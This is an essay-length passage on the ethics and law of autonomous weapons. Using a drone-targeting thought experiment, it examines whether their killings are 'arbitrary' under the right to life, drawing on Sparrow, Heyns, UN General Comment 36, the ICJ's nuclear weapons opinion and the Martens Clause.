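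The two arguments also differ about landmines. Purves and colleagues consider a "smart" mine that can tell soldiers from civilians. They accept that their objection applies to this mine but not to an ordinary one, because only the smart mine chooses whom to kill. They add that the smart mine would still be better at sparing civilians. But it is odd that adding a sensor that protects civilians should give a mine a moral fault it did not have before. The arbitrariness argument avoids this oddity only by condemning both mines.

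### Respect between enemies

In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) concedes to supporters of autonomous weapons that in some settings the machines might be more reliable than people at telling lawful from unlawful targets. Few civilians are present in submarine warfare, for example, and tanks usually look different from cars on radar and infrared sensors. He concludes that the weapons are not inherently indiscriminate and looks for another explanation of why killing by robot seems wrong.

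He finds it in an article on war by the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Nagel held that whatever we do intentionally to another person must be "aimed at him as a subject", so that he could recognise it as a response to him. A soldier who shoots at a machine-gunner is responding to what the gunner is doing. If the soldier instead threatens the gunner's child to make the gunner stop, he is using the child without responding to anything about her.

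Sparrow thinks the rule of distinction comes from this idea. A soldier who asks whether someone is a fighter accepts that the person may have a right not to be attacked, and so acknowledges that person's humanity even while preparing to kill them. When an autonomous weapon selects the target, nobody has this relationship with the person targeted. Sparrow writes that, in some fundamental sense, nobody decides whether that person should live or die.

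If this is right, the man in version B is wronged even though he is a lawful target, and better sensors would not prevent this, which is what the arbitrariness argument has to establish. But Sparrow admits that this strongest form of his argument works only if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is a tool, the killer is the commander who launched it, and the commander can have the required relationship with the target.

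The commander in version B does not know whom the drone will find. Sparrow replies that an officer who fires a cruise missile at a point 1,000 kilometres away probably does not know whom he will kill either. A mine attacks whoever steps on it, so when a soldier lays one, there may be no fact yet about whom it will attack. Many people are uneasy about these weapons too, but Sparrow thinks it might be unfair to reject robots on this ground while accepting other weapons that kill unknown people.

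He is less sure whether every robot is merely a tool. The more a robot's supporters praise its ability to make complex decisions alone, the harder it is to believe that it only carries out its commander's intention. But he accepts that some planned weapons will probably have no agency. The drone in version B, which compares shapes with a description of a person carrying a rifle, seems to be one of them.

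A more sophisticated machine might count as the killer, but this is a problem for anyone who also relies on Asaro's claim about delegation, which assumes that machines are not responsible agents. The machine would have to be enough of an agent to kill someone without having the agency needed to respect anyone. That is possible, and an attack dog may be an example. But when a handler sets a dog on someone, we say that the handler attacked that person, and we hold the handler responsible.

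Even so, many people would think it degrading to set dogs on an enemy soldier who could lawfully be shot. Sparrow's fallback argument is similar, in that he thinks making people liable to be killed by robots treats them like vermin. He compares this with mutilating corpses, which is a war crime because it expresses contempt for the dead, even though it causes them no suffering. What counts as mutilation depends partly on custom, but the duty to respect the dead is more fundamental and much less likely to change.

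Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that a missile kills in the same way whether a robot, a remote pilot or a helicopter crew fires it. Sparrow answers that if the robot is a tool, the commander's weapon is the robot together with its missile. We can then ask whether sending a robot is an acceptable way to kill, just as we can ask whether sending dogs is.

Sparrow says the resulting case is much weaker than critics might prefer, but strong enough to justify a treaty. It is too weak to support the arbitrariness argument, because customs can change. If soldiers on all sides came to see autonomous weapons as ordinary, and perhaps welcomed them because they hit fewer bystanders, launching one might no longer express contempt. Disrespectful treatment also need not make a killing arbitrary. If soldiers lawfully kill an enemy and then mutilate his body, they commit a serious wrong, but the killing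 remains lawful.

Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, acknowledge that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter whether a person or a machine kills a combatant. They propose a "martial contract" under which soldiers give up their immunity only to attacks by other humans. The man in version B would then have a complaint of his own, since he never gave a machine permission to attack him.

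But few soldiers have agreed to anything so specific, and conscripts may not have agreed to fight at all. If the contract describes what soldiers actually accept, it may not rule out autonomous weapons, since soldiers already face mines and homing missiles and may come to accept more. We could instead take it to describe what soldiers are entitled to insist on, but we would still need to know why they may insist on a human.

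The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* suggests that people in a relationship can exchange reasons about how they should be treated. Most targets in war get no chance to do this, just as they get no hearing in court. But a soldier who surrenders does communicate with his enemy, and this changes what the enemy is permitted to do to him.

Sparrow discusses whether soldiers could carry "surrender beacons" that signal to a machine that they have stopped fighting. A beacon would not protect someone lying unconscious who had no chance to surrender, and a computer might mistake him for a soldier waiting in ambush. This is a strong objection to using autonomous weapons against infantry, but it concerns people whom nobody may lawfully attack. It does not apply to the man in the drone case, who had not surrendered and was not wounded.

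### The freedom not to shoot

The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus argues that the moral difference is that a human soldier can decide not to shoot. He may do so out of pity or doubt, even when the law and his orders permit him to kill. An autonomous drone may fail to fire, but not because it has decided to spare someone.

Heyns makes much the same point when he says that people sometimes hold back because an attack would be "lawful, but it's awful". He gives the example of Franz Stigler, a German fighter pilot who came upon a damaged Allied bomber in December 1943. Shooting it down would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross, but he escorted it to safety to keep other German planes from firing on it. Heyns accepts that people about to be attacked seldom have a real chance of appealing to the enemy's humanity, but he thinks there would be less hope of mercy if machines held the power to kill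 or spare them.

The loss is real, but it does not obviously wrong each person a machine kills. We admire Stigler because he did more than he had to. If he had shot the bomber down, he would have attacked a lawful target, and few people would say that he had killed its crew arbitrarily.

Perhaps people can have a right to a chance of mercy without having a right to mercy itself. A prisoner sentenced to death may be entitled to ask for a pardon that nobody is obliged to grant. This version of the argument fits Heyns's comparison with the mandatory death penalty. But fighters have no equivalent right under the law of war, and artillery crews may lawfully fire even when they have no chance to spare particular people.

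A soldier who is free to hold fire when permitted to shoot an enemy is also free to shoot a prisoner against orders. Whether people would on balance be safer with him than with a machine is an empirical question. Programmers can build in some restraint, for instance by having a robot fire only when fired upon. That would save some people whom the law allows soldiers to kill, but it would not cover a situation like Stigler's unless somebody had anticipated it.

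Version B does not entirely remove the freedom not to shoot either, because the commander could have decided not to launch. A shorter mission or a working radio link would also give him some chance to reconsider. Leveringhaus's argument is therefore a good reason to keep the option of not shooting open for as long as possible, but how far it stays open is a matter of degree.

### Human dignity

Heyns thinks that the right to life protects a dignified life and not merely biological survival. He points out that a person who may lawfully be killed keeps his other rights, including his right to dignity. Dignity requires us to take each person seriously as a separate and irreplaceable individual. An algorithm handles its targets as data, and each death is indistinguishable from that of anyone else who was in range. Heyns concludes that a fully autonomous weapon reduces a person to an object for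 destruction.

Heyns draws on the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, which gives everyone an explicit right to respect for their dignity, whereas the International Covenant mentions dignity only in passing. The African Commission, which interprets the Charter, has linked this right to the right to life and described what they protect as a dignified life. Heyns also thinks that people care how their lives end, and that being killed by a machine is a worse way to die. He sees a threat to the dignity of people on the attacking side too, because they give up their role as moral agents when a machine kills in their name.

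One precedent Heyns cites is a 2006 ruling by Germany's Constitutional Court. The court struck down a law that allowed the defence minister to order a hijacked airliner shot down, partly because shooting it down would violate the dignity of the people on board. The ruling applied even if doing so would save many people on the ground. Heyns thinks Parliament was wrong partly because it decided in advance, about a hypothetical case, that a category of people may be killed.

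The ruling supports his view that dignity can limit what a state may do to save lives. But it concerned innocent passengers whom the state would have killed to save others, while the man in the drone case was a fighter. Like the comparison with the mandatory death penalty, this one is also weaker in war, where commanders may target categories of people.

The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argued in 2019 that campaigners against autonomous weapons should put dignity first. Campaigners had relied heavily on the objection that machines cannot tell civilians from fighters, which might no longer hold if the technology improves. An objection based on dignity would still apply. Their advice is sensible if campaigners can say what dignity requires.

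The philosophers Dieter Birnbacher and Ariadna Pop and the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey doubt that dignity can support the argument. They object that the concept is unclear and that other weapons offend against dignity too. Heyns's article illustrates the lack of clarity. He uses dignity to cover individual consideration, the hope of mercy, the manner of death and the moral agency of the attackers, and he adds the unequal risk when machines fight people. A drone pilot in a distant office faces no risk but can consider each target individually, and it is unclear from Heyns's account how far such an attack preserves the target's dignity.

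The comparison with other weapons is even harder to answer. A person burned to death by a pilot's firebomb surely dies a worse death than one killed instantly by a robot. Heyns acknowledges that the physical manner of death may be the same but says the difference lies in who or what decided to use force. He adds that bystanders who die in an attack on someone else are even more clearly reduced to objects. But a pilot who bombs a bridge, expecting a family nearby to die, has not responded to anything about that family either, and the law may permit the attack.

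A defender can say that these other attacks are also undignified and that one wrong doesn't excuse another. Sharkey, who opposes autonomous weapons, accepted in 2019 that these weapons offend against dignity in several ways. Because other weapons do too, she advised opponents to combine several kinds of objection rather than rely on dignity alone. That is reasonable for a campaign, but the arbitrariness argument depends on a difference between machines and other weapons. If bombs and robots both offend against dignity, and only some deaths from bombs are arbitrary, then offending against dignity cannot be what makes every death by robot arbitrary.

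Heyns also thinks that the problem disappears when people have meaningful control over the weapon. In his example, people send a machine into a building after one identified commander. The commander still faces a machine, cannot appeal to its mercy, and dies as he would have if the weapon were fully autonomous. Human control at the launch does not answer those complaints. It ensures only that a person deliberated about killing him. Dignity was supposed to explain why such deliberation matters, but in this case respecting the commander's dignity seems to mean only that someone deliberated.

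The philosopher Leonard Kahn offered a more exact standard in 2022. On his account, an attack in a just war shows basic respect for dignity if it is militarily necessary, distinguishes fighters from civilians, does not intentionally harm civilians, and keeps incidental harm to them as low as possible. Kahn therefore favours restricting autonomous weapons rather than banning them all. A machine would meet the standard if it acted as a responsible soldier would, and he leaves open whether any machine can do so.

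We could test a weapon against Kahn's standard, but Heyns would say that the standard leaves out what concerns him. It treats dignity as a matter of what the attacker does, so the man in version B would have no complaint. Anyone who thinks he does have a complaint has to add a requirement about the decision-maker and defend it, which brings back the questions about reasons and respect.

### Flawed soldiers and human understanding

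Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international law, published a critique of these arguments in the *Harvard National Security Journal* in 2023. He concludes that when it comes to obeying the law of war, "humans are the problem, not the solution". He argues that opponents of autonomous weapons idealise human soldiers by writing as if they brought morality and dignity to killing. Real soldiers, in his view, are subject to overconfidence, stereotyping and many other biases that training does little to correct.

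Schwarz and Renic replied in the same journal in 2025 that no criticism they know of depends on soldiers being good. They object that a machine cannot understand human situations, vulnerability or the horror of a violent death. They think lawmakers designed the law of war around the capacities and limits of flawed humans. A biased soldier can understand what he is doing when he kills someone, which is part of why we can hold him to the law.

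The claim that only a being who understands death may decide to inflict it is a fair answer to much of Heller's evidence. Psychological studies of bias count against anyone who expects soldiers to be merciful or accurate, but they do not bear on this claim. Heller also objects, however, that opponents of autonomous weapons treat the machine as if it made a human kind of decision. In his view, humans determine which kinds of people and objects it will attack, so the decision already involves that understanding.

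He compares this with "reconnaissance by fire", in which soldiers choose a place where enemies may be hiding and shoot at it, knowing little or nothing about the individuals there. Schwarz and Renic answer that such a soldier still understands what it means to kill a person, even without knowing whom he may kill. But the commander who launches version B also understands what it means to kill a person.

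Schwarz and Renic ask whether someone who programs a system without knowing exactly what it will do exercises enough judgement for the killing to count as a human decision. They think not, because the systems that worry them select from a much broader range of targets than the Mark 46 and the CAPTOR, older naval weapons that Heller cites as precedents. Their argument is persuasive for the month-long search of a province, but much less so for the thirty-minute search of the desert.

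Their criticism of Heller's optimism is stronger. He relies on one company's claim of 94.78% accuracy in recognising objects and on another's claim to detect weapons with nearly 95% certainty. The second figure comes from a promotional video for a product that looks for concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls and hotels. Both figures are little evidence of how well a system would work on a battlefield, where people hide and try to deceive the sensors. But this criticism is about performance, and better evidence could overcome it.

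One of Schwarz and Renic's own examples is a problem for anyone who thinks a human decision-maker is enough. Operators of the American targeting system Maven can approve as many as 80 targets in an hour, which is one every 45 seconds without pausing. Such an operator understands what death is, as Schwarz and Renic require, but is close to the button-presser whom Asaro compared to an automaton.

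## What "arbitrary" means in the human right to life

Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights recognizes every human being's "inherent right to life", requires states to protect that right by law, and says that "No one shall be arbitrarily deprived of his life." The Covenant does not define "arbitrarily". According to Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), the negotiators thought the word covered unjust killings as well as unlawful ones. If so, a moral objection to killing by machine could also be a legal objection.

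The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36* (2018) is the fullest guide to the meaning of "arbitrary". The Committee consists of independent experts who monitor how states apply the Covenant. Courts and governments often follow the Committee's general comments, but these do not bind them as the Covenant does. (Heyns reported to a different body, the Human Rights Council, whose members are governments.)

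In paragraph 10, the Committee reasons that a rule against arbitrary killing implies that some killings are not arbitrary, and gives self-defence as an example. The main test is in paragraph 12. A killing is generally arbitrary if it is inconsistent with international or domestic law. But a killing can comply with a state's own law and still be arbitrary, so the Committee reads the word more broadly, to include "inappropriateness, injustice, lack of predictability and due process of law", as well as reasonableness, necessity and proportionality. The Committee does not say who must make the decision to kill.

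The Committee does treat one kind of motive as relevant, since under paragraph 61 any killing based on discrimination is automatically arbitrary. If the officer in version A approves the strike because he hates the man's people, he may make the death arbitrary in law, although one could reply that the strike was really based on the man's being an enemy fighter. Nobody hated the man in version B, but Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons would probably discriminate too, because developers can build their own biases into the software or train it on skewed data. This is a serious risk, but having an officer approve each strike may not remove it. As Human Rights Watch points out, people who do not understand why a system recommended a target may be unable to correct its errors.

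### Arbitrary killing in war

The man in the drone case died in an armed conflict, where the International Court of Justice has applied a narrower test. The court applied this test in its advisory opinion *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), after the UN General Assembly asked whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was ever lawful. Some states had argued that any use of these weapons would violate Article 6.

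The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reprints the court's answer in its casebook. In paragraph 25, the court agreed that the right not to be killed arbitrarily continues in war, but held that the *lex specialis*, the more specialised body of law, then determines what is arbitrary. In hostilities, this is the law of armed conflict. Lawyers have to use that law to decide whether a death caused by "a certain weapon in warfare" is arbitrary. The answer cannot be "deduced from the terms of the Covenant itself".

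The states that cited Article 6 tried to use the right to life to condemn a weapon, as the arbitrariness argument does, and the court did not allow this even for nuclear weapons. An advisory opinion does not bind governments, but the UN Human Rights Committee reached a similar conclusion in 2018. In paragraph 64, it says that lethal force consistent with humanitarian law and other applicable international law is "in general, not arbitrary", while indiscriminate attacks and attacks that ignore proportionality or precautions violate Article 6. Heyns accepted in 2017 that humanitarian law determines what is arbitrary in hostilities. Human Rights Watch also accepts this and quotes Manfred Nowak's leading commentary on the Covenant, which defines arbitrary killings in armed conflict as those that "contradict the humanitarian laws of war".

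This creates a problem for the arbitrariness argument whether or not humanitarian law requires a human being to decide on each use of lethal force.

If it does, the attack in version B was unlawful because nobody approved it, and the man's death was arbitrary for that reason. But we would already know that the attack was unlawful without considering the right to life, so calling the death arbitrary adds no separate ground for condemning it.

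If humanitarian law does not require a human decision, the attack was lawful because it met the requirements of distinction, proportionality and precautions. The death was therefore not arbitrary as the court interpreted Article 6.

Asaro and Heyns cannot avoid the dilemma by arguing that humanitarian law must require a human decision because killing without one is arbitrary. This reasoning would be circular, because in war we have to know what humanitarian law requires before we can tell whether a killing is arbitrary.

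Article 6 would still matter if version B broke humanitarian law. The state would have to investigate the death and compensate the man's family, and the Committee could question the government about the death when reviewing its reports. These are good reasons for campaigners to use human rights law, but they concern the consequences of a violation rather than whether one occurred.

Whether humanitarian law contains the requirement depends largely on how one reads the Hague Convention and the Martens Clause. The ICRC, the body most closely associated with that law, has taken a cautious position, which *To Use AI or Not to Use AI* (Shany, 2024) discusses. In 2021 the ICRC recommended a ban on using autonomous weapons against people, but it proposed this as a new rule and based it mainly on ethics. It did not claim that existing humanitarian law contains such a ban, although it found it hard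 to imagine realistic combat in which using the weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of violating that law.

### Whether the wider wording offers a way out

The Committee wrote that lawful force in war is "in general" not arbitrary, which leaves room for exceptions. It also did not limit paragraph 12 to peacetime. A defender of the arbitrariness argument could therefore say that version B complies with humanitarian law but is still unjust, unpredictable or lacking in due process.

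Shany gives this approach some support. He thinks human rights law can express concerns about dignity, transparency and accountability for which humanitarian law has no dedicated terms. He also says one could claim that delegating life-and-death decisions to machines is, on its face, incompatible with a right to life with dignity. If he is right, complying with humanitarian law may not always be enough. But a defender of this approach still has to show which of the wider elements every autonomous weapon would violate.

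Predictability seems the most obvious candidate. The Committee took predictability from earlier cases about detention, where officials might lock someone up on a whim. In paragraph 19 it asks states to define the grounds for killing precisely enough to prevent arbitrary interpretation. Version B does fairly well by this standard because the commander sets the target description before the launch, though a weapon that kept learning might not. The ICRC's 2021 recommendations include a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, which makes sense only if some autonomous weapons are predictable enough.

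The term "injustice" is broad enough to include almost any moral objection, so someone who calls version B unjust has to say what the injustice is, and will probably appeal to reasons, respect or dignity. If one of those arguments succeeded, the term would make it relevant to the Covenant, but it cannot make a weak argument stronger.

A more distinctively legal argument draws on due process. The legal scholar Eliav Lieblich described it to governments at a CCW meeting in Geneva, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion* (Lieblich, 2016). Administrative law governs how officials use their powers, and it generally requires them to exercise the discretion they have. For example, a licensing officer who rejects every applicant under thirty without reading the forms has not considered their cases, even if she would have rejected some of them anyway. Lieblich argues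 that an autonomous weapon has the same fault, because its program has settled the decision in advance. In his view, using power on "bound discretion" in this way is "per se arbitrary".

This is a better legal basis for the claim Heyns reported than anything in the Committee's list, because it explains how a decision could be arbitrary even when its result was right. However, Lieblich applies it only to machines incapable of human-like metacognition, roughly the ability to reflect on one's own thinking. It is therefore an objection to a type of machine, even if that type includes every weapon now in use.

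The comparison with officials also depends on soldiers owing each target a decision. A tax office that charges everyone the rate fixed by law does not act arbitrarily, because the law gives it no choice about individual taxpayers. Soldiers may spare an enemy fighter, but it is not clear that they owe him a decision about whether to do so. Lieblich thinks administrative law complements humanitarian law on this point. But humanitarian law allows commanders to target fighters as a category, and a duty to consider each fighter would change that law considerably. One would need evidence that states have accepted the change.

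Heyns argues that the right to life has two components, a ban on arbitrary killing and a duty to ensure accountability when it occurs, and that a state violates the right if it fails in either. If nobody can be held accountable for an autonomous weapon's mistakes, using it may violate Article 6 even if the mistakes are rare. This argument avoids the dilemma because it does not rely on a special meaning of "arbitrary".

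But nothing went wrong in the drone case, and the state remains answerable when something does. In paragraph 15, the UN Human Rights Committee says that a state that authorises private guards to use lethal force must limit their powers, monitor and train them, and take responsibility if they fail to comply with Article 6. Shany thinks that similar duties could extend to military AI. The comparison suggests that a state could not escape responsibility by saying that the software made the decision. It does not show that a state may delegate the same power to software, because the guards are people.

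The Committee also says in paragraph 64 that states should, in general, disclose their criteria for attacks and how they identify targets. An army could disclose a written target description more easily than an officer's impression of an image. It might have more trouble explaining criteria that a classifier had learned from examples. Accountability is therefore a reason to demand records and software that people can understand, and to reject weapons that lack them.

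### What human rights bodies have said about autonomous weapons

In paragraph 65, the UN Human Rights Committee says that developing autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raises difficult legal and ethical questions, including who would be legally responsible for their use. It concludes that states should neither develop nor deploy such weapons, in war or peace, "unless it has been established" that using them would comply with Article 6 and the rest of international law.

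If every killing by such a weapon were arbitrary, nobody could ever establish that the weapon met the Committee's condition. A defender of the argument could answer that the Committee expected no weapon to meet it, but a plain prohibition would then have been simpler. The Committee's endnote cites only paragraphs 113 and 114 of Heyns's 2013 report, where he recommends a moratorium and a panel of experts, and not paragraphs 89 and 90, where he presents the arbitrariness argument.

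Shany, who was on the Committee when it adopted the text, reads it as a call for a moratorium and extra caution. He thinks future weapons might comply with human rights law once there is enough evidence about their performance and states have adequate safeguards. These safeguards include real-time control, so some of the weapons he would accept may still need a person watching them. He speaks only for himself, but his reading fits the word "unless" much better than one that rules out compliance.

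The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which oversees Africa's main human rights treaty, had already gone further in its *General Comment No. 3 on the African Charter*, a guide to the right to life adopted in November 2015. According to Just Security, paragraph 35 says that any machine autonomy in selecting human targets or using force "should be subject to meaningful human control". Heyns notes that the same paragraph says states should consider using new weapons technologies in hostilities only if these "strengthen the protection of the right to life of those affected". A weapon that killed fewer civilians than soldiers do might meet the second requirement but still fail the first if no human controlled it.

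Asaro could reasonably cite the Commission's general comment as support, since it treats human control as a requirement in addition to good results. But the Commission does not require a person to approve each attack, and the commander who watched the patrol enter the desert before launching version B may have had meaningful control. NANHRI, the network of African national human rights institutions, says the general comment sets no new standards and gives the Commission's perspective on an existing right. If so, the requirement would have to follow from the Charter itself. The Charter's explicit right to dignity is a plausible source, but the Covenant has no such provision.

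### The drone over a town at peace

Now suppose police use the drone in a town at peace. They have reports of a gunman and launch version B to search for people carrying rifles. There is no armed conflict, so humanitarian law does not apply and the dilemma does not arise.

The police may use potentially lethal force only when strictly necessary to protect life or prevent serious injury from an imminent threat. The UN Human Rights Committee adds that they may not use it even to stop a convict from escaping if he does not seriously and imminently endanger anyone. Carrying a rifle does not by itself meet this standard. The killing of a hunter on his way home would therefore be arbitrary whether version B killed him or an officer in version A approved the shot because he was carrying a rifle.

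We can make the test fairer by changing the target description so that the software attacks only a person who is aiming a rifle at somebody else. In war, the commander could say that he had already decided on the deaths by choosing a lawful category of targets, but the police commander cannot. When she launched the drone, nobody was aiming at anyone, and she could not have known that shooting this man would be strictly necessary twenty minutes later. The Geneva Academy's *Defending the Boundary*, a briefing on autonomous weapons and human rights, contrasts a duty to "individuate the use of force" under human rights law with the scope for "categorical killing" under humanitarian law.

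In a 2016 article, Heyns argued that autonomous weapons give even stronger reasons for concern in law enforcement than in war. Police officers, unlike soldiers, have a duty to protect the public, and the judgements that human rights law demands of them require more personal involvement. He concluded that fully autonomous weapons should have no role in policing. He did not object to machine autonomy where people keep meaningful control. He thought it could extend what they can do, but that they should then meet higher standards of responsibility.

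Some of his concerns about policing apply even when a person decides to fire. In 2014 he told the UN General Assembly that remote-controlled weapons reduce officers' personal involvement in using force, which raises the question of who is responsible if things go wrong (Common Dreams, 2014). He also asked whether these weapons should be as readily lawful for police as for armies.

Human Rights Watch says that police force must be necessary and proportionate, and that lethal force must be a last resort. Software that recognises a weapon on video may miss what the person's voice or face reveals about his intentions. Protesters sometimes carry mock weapons, helmets or gas masks as part of their message. People may also behave differently in front of a machine, and it could mistake their fear for aggression. An officer can talk to a suspect and appeal to his reason or emotions, and Human Rights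 Watch thinks a machine is unlikely to do this equally well. The organisation concludes that the use of force by autonomous weapons would be arbitrary and unlawful.

Most of these points are about how well machines would perform. Human Rights Watch often presents them as predictions, saying for example that it "seems unlikely" that a machine could ever interpret people as accurately as a person does. It also concedes that the right to life does not require compassion as such, although compassion can help an officer to use no more force than necessary. In case machines do overcome these difficulties, it relies on a separate argument about dignity.

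Shany makes the strongest legal reply. Like Heller, he says we should compare machines with realistic people, not ideal ones. He writes about soldiers, but the point applies at least as well to police officers who shoot because they are afraid. If the gunman aims only at the drone, nobody is in danger, so the law would not permit the drone to kill him, whereas an officer in its place could lawfully fire in self-defence.

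Heyns agrees that machines should be compared with human beings, but thinks that matching the average soldier is too low a standard. We expect more of a medical specialist than of a general practitioner, and more of airlines than of drivers. Colleagues also tend to sympathise with soldiers who kill unlawfully and treat them leniently, and he does not want to extend that leniency to machines. These are good reasons to set a demanding standard, but a machine could in principle meet one.

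The duty to plan operations carefully gives a more practical reason to keep a person in the loop. In paragraph 13, the UN Human Rights Committee says that police must plan their actions to minimise the risk to life. It cites *McCann v. United Kingdom*, decided by the European Court of Human Rights in 1995. British soldiers had shot dead three IRA members in Gibraltar because they wrongly believed the three were about to detonate a bomb. The court accepted that the soldiers' honest belief justified their shots, but found that the state had violated the right to life by controlling and organising the operation badly.

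A drone has no honest belief for a court to examine, so judges would have to concentrate on what the police did before it fired. If the police had a working radio link and time to ask an officer, they would struggle to explain why they did not ask her, since she might have noticed that the rifle was a toy. This is a strong argument for version A in most police operations, but it does not apply where the officer could only add delay without reducing the risk.

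The Committee has imposed an unconditional ban in one setting, peaceful assembly. According to Human Rights Watch, the Committee wrote in its General Comment 37 of 2020 that weapons that can use lethal force against participants without meaningful human intervention "must never be used for law enforcement during an assembly". Unlike paragraph 65, this ban has no "unless" clause. It is easy to defend, because demonstrations are crowded and confusing and police can seldom lawfully shoot at anyone there. But the Committee did not extend it to all policing.

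The hardest case for the arbitrariness argument in policing is one with no time for a human to approve the shot. Suppose the gunman has already killed two hostages and is about to shoot a third. The drone correctly recognises this and fires half a second before he does, and an officer would have fired too late. The force is strictly necessary, no alternative is left, and the shot hits only him. His death is not arbitrary by any of the Committee's tests, unless due process includes a right to have a human make the decision. Asaro thinks it does, but no such right appears in the Covenant or the general comment.

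## The Hague Convention, the Martens Clause and the principle of humanity

In wartime, the man's death in version B was arbitrary only if humanitarian law required a person to approve the attack. Asaro thinks the law implicitly requires this, and Heyns gives the legal grounds for that view in paragraph 89 of his report. He writes that most legal and moral codes assume that human beings will make the decision when a life is at stake. As evidence, he cites Hague Convention IV, which requires any combatant "to be commanded by a person", and the Martens Clause, which requires armies to apply "the principle of humanity".

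### Who may fight

The phrase about command comes from the Regulations annexed to Hague Convention IV of 1907, formally the *Convention Respecting the Laws and Customs of War on Land*. Article 1 of the Regulations extends the laws, rights and duties of war beyond regular armies to militias and volunteer corps that meet four conditions. They must have a commander "responsible for his subordinates", wear an emblem recognisable at a distance, carry their arms openly, and follow the laws and customs of war.

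Heyns's summary is broader than the Convention's text. Article 1 sets conditions that irregular groups must meet to count as lawful fighters, or "belligerents". It does not apply them to "any combatant", although the drafters presumably expected armies to meet them too. Article 2 recognises some fighters who have no commander. People in unoccupied territory who take up arms as the enemy approaches, without time to organise, are belligerents if they carry their arms openly and respect the laws of war.

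The conditions mattered mainly because they determined how an army treated the people it captured. A belligerent became a prisoner of war, whereas a civilian who had fired on the army's troops might be shot. The question of prisoner-of-war status does not arise for a captured drone.

Version B does not seem to break the rule either. If the drone is a weapon, Article 1 does not apply to it. Heyns warns that autonomy blurs the line between weapons and warriors, but even if we treat the drone as a fighter, it still has a commander, the person who launched it. Article 1 would be an obstacle to a militia whose members took orders from a computer program, but that is a question about who commands, not about how a weapon selects its targets.

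The best case for extending the rule relies on its purpose. The delegates at The Hague wanted somebody at the head of each group who could give orders, keep discipline and answer for what the group did. Other provisions also assume that a person is in charge. Article 26 requires the officer in command of an attacking force to try to warn the authorities before a bombardment. Additional Protocol I of 1977, the main modern treaty on the conduct of hostilities, addresses its rule on proportionality to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". If a weapon acts in ways that nobody controls, perhaps no person is doing what these rules require.

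Amoroso (2017), in *Jus in bello and jus ad bellum arguments against autonomy in weapons*, gives a reason to take this worry seriously. A commander is answerable for war crimes by subordinates if he knew or should have known about them and failed to act. Amoroso thinks this rule works badly for weapons that behave unpredictably and react faster than any supervisor. A soldier who commits a war crime is guilty, and the commander may be too, but when an autonomous weapon does the same thing, there is almost never a direct perpetrator, so only people indirectly involved can answer for it. One could argue that nobody is "responsible for" a subordinate whose behavior he cannot predict.

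That is a good argument against sending version B to search a province for a month. It does not support requiring someone to approve each attack, because under Article 1 a militia leader was responsible for fighters who chose their own targets, and he did not have to approve each shot.

A treaty can also assume something without prohibiting the alternative. The delegates of 1907 mostly wrote about people because people did nearly all the fighting, but they knew of weapons that kill without a human decision at the moment of attack. On the same day, the conference adopted a separate convention on automatic contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. It restricted how navies could use these mines but did not ban them.

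### The clause and its origin

The Martens Clause is named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat and jurist who proposed it at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. Mauri explains in *The Holy See's Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* that the delegates were arguing about civilians who took up arms against an occupying army. The military powers wanted to treat them as *franc-tireurs*, irregular fighters whom the occupier could execute. Smaller states expected to be occupied and wanted these civilians to have combatant status. The clause left the dispute unresolved but declared that people whom the new rules did not cover still had some protection.

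The preamble to the 1899 *Convention (II) with Respect to the Laws and Customs of War* makes the connection explicit by declaring, immediately after the Martens Clause, that Articles 1 and 2 of the Regulations "especially" must be understood in this sense. The *Convention Respecting the Laws and Customs of War on Land* (1907) repeats the declaration. Heyns's two pieces of evidence therefore belong to the same bargain about who may fight. The clause was meant to help, among others, fighters who did not satisfy Article 1, some because they had no commander.

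In the sentence before the clause, the governments state that they do not intend cases without a written rule to "be left to the arbitrary judgment of the military commanders". The judgement they called arbitrary was that of human beings, and their remedy was to put commanders under the law. Nothing in the preamble suggests that a decision stops being arbitrary because a person makes it.

The wording has changed since then. Lawyers now usually cite the version in Additional Protocol I, which Human Rights Watch quotes at the start of a 2018 report on the clause.

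| | 1899 | Additional Protocol I, 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the treaty | Preamble, with a reference to Articles 1 and 2 on who may fight | Article 1, among the general principles |
| When it applies | "Until a more complete code of the laws of war is issued", in cases outside the Regulations | In cases outside the Protocol and other international agreements |
| Whom it protects | "populations and belligerents" | "civilians and combatants" |
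| Custom | "usages established between civilized nations" | "established custom" |
| Humanity | "the laws of humanity" | "the principles of humanity" |
| Conscience | "the requirements of the public conscience" | "the dictates of public conscience" |

The Martens Clause looked like a stopgap in 1899, but the Protocol sets no time limit on it and does not connect it to the question of who may fight. Human Rights Watch notes that the ICRC's commentary gives two reasons for including it again. The first is that no code is ever complete, so nobody should assume that whatever the treaties do not forbid is allowed. The second is that the principles should apply however technology develops. Most treaties since 1925 that ban or restrict weapons refer to the clause, including the CCW in its preamble. Its origin in a quarrel about occupation is therefore no reason to ignore it when judging a new weapon.

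But both versions are less direct than Heyns's paraphrase. The clause protects people under "the principles of international law" and lists custom, humanity and public conscience as the sources of these principles. It does not separately require anyone to apply a principle of humanity. Lawyers disagree mainly about whether a moral principle can become law this way without first becoming custom or part of a treaty.

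### Three readings

On the narrowest reading, the clause only restates that customary law still binds governments in cases no treaty covers. A custom becomes law when states follow it because they believe they are legally obliged to. In a 2017 post on an ICRC blog, Sparrow observes that powerful states have typically preferred this reading. Human Rights Watch objects that it makes the clause's references to humanity and public conscience redundant, although lawyers normally interpret a treaty so that each of its terms has a meaning. On the narrow reading, version B was unlawful only if customary law already requires human approval.

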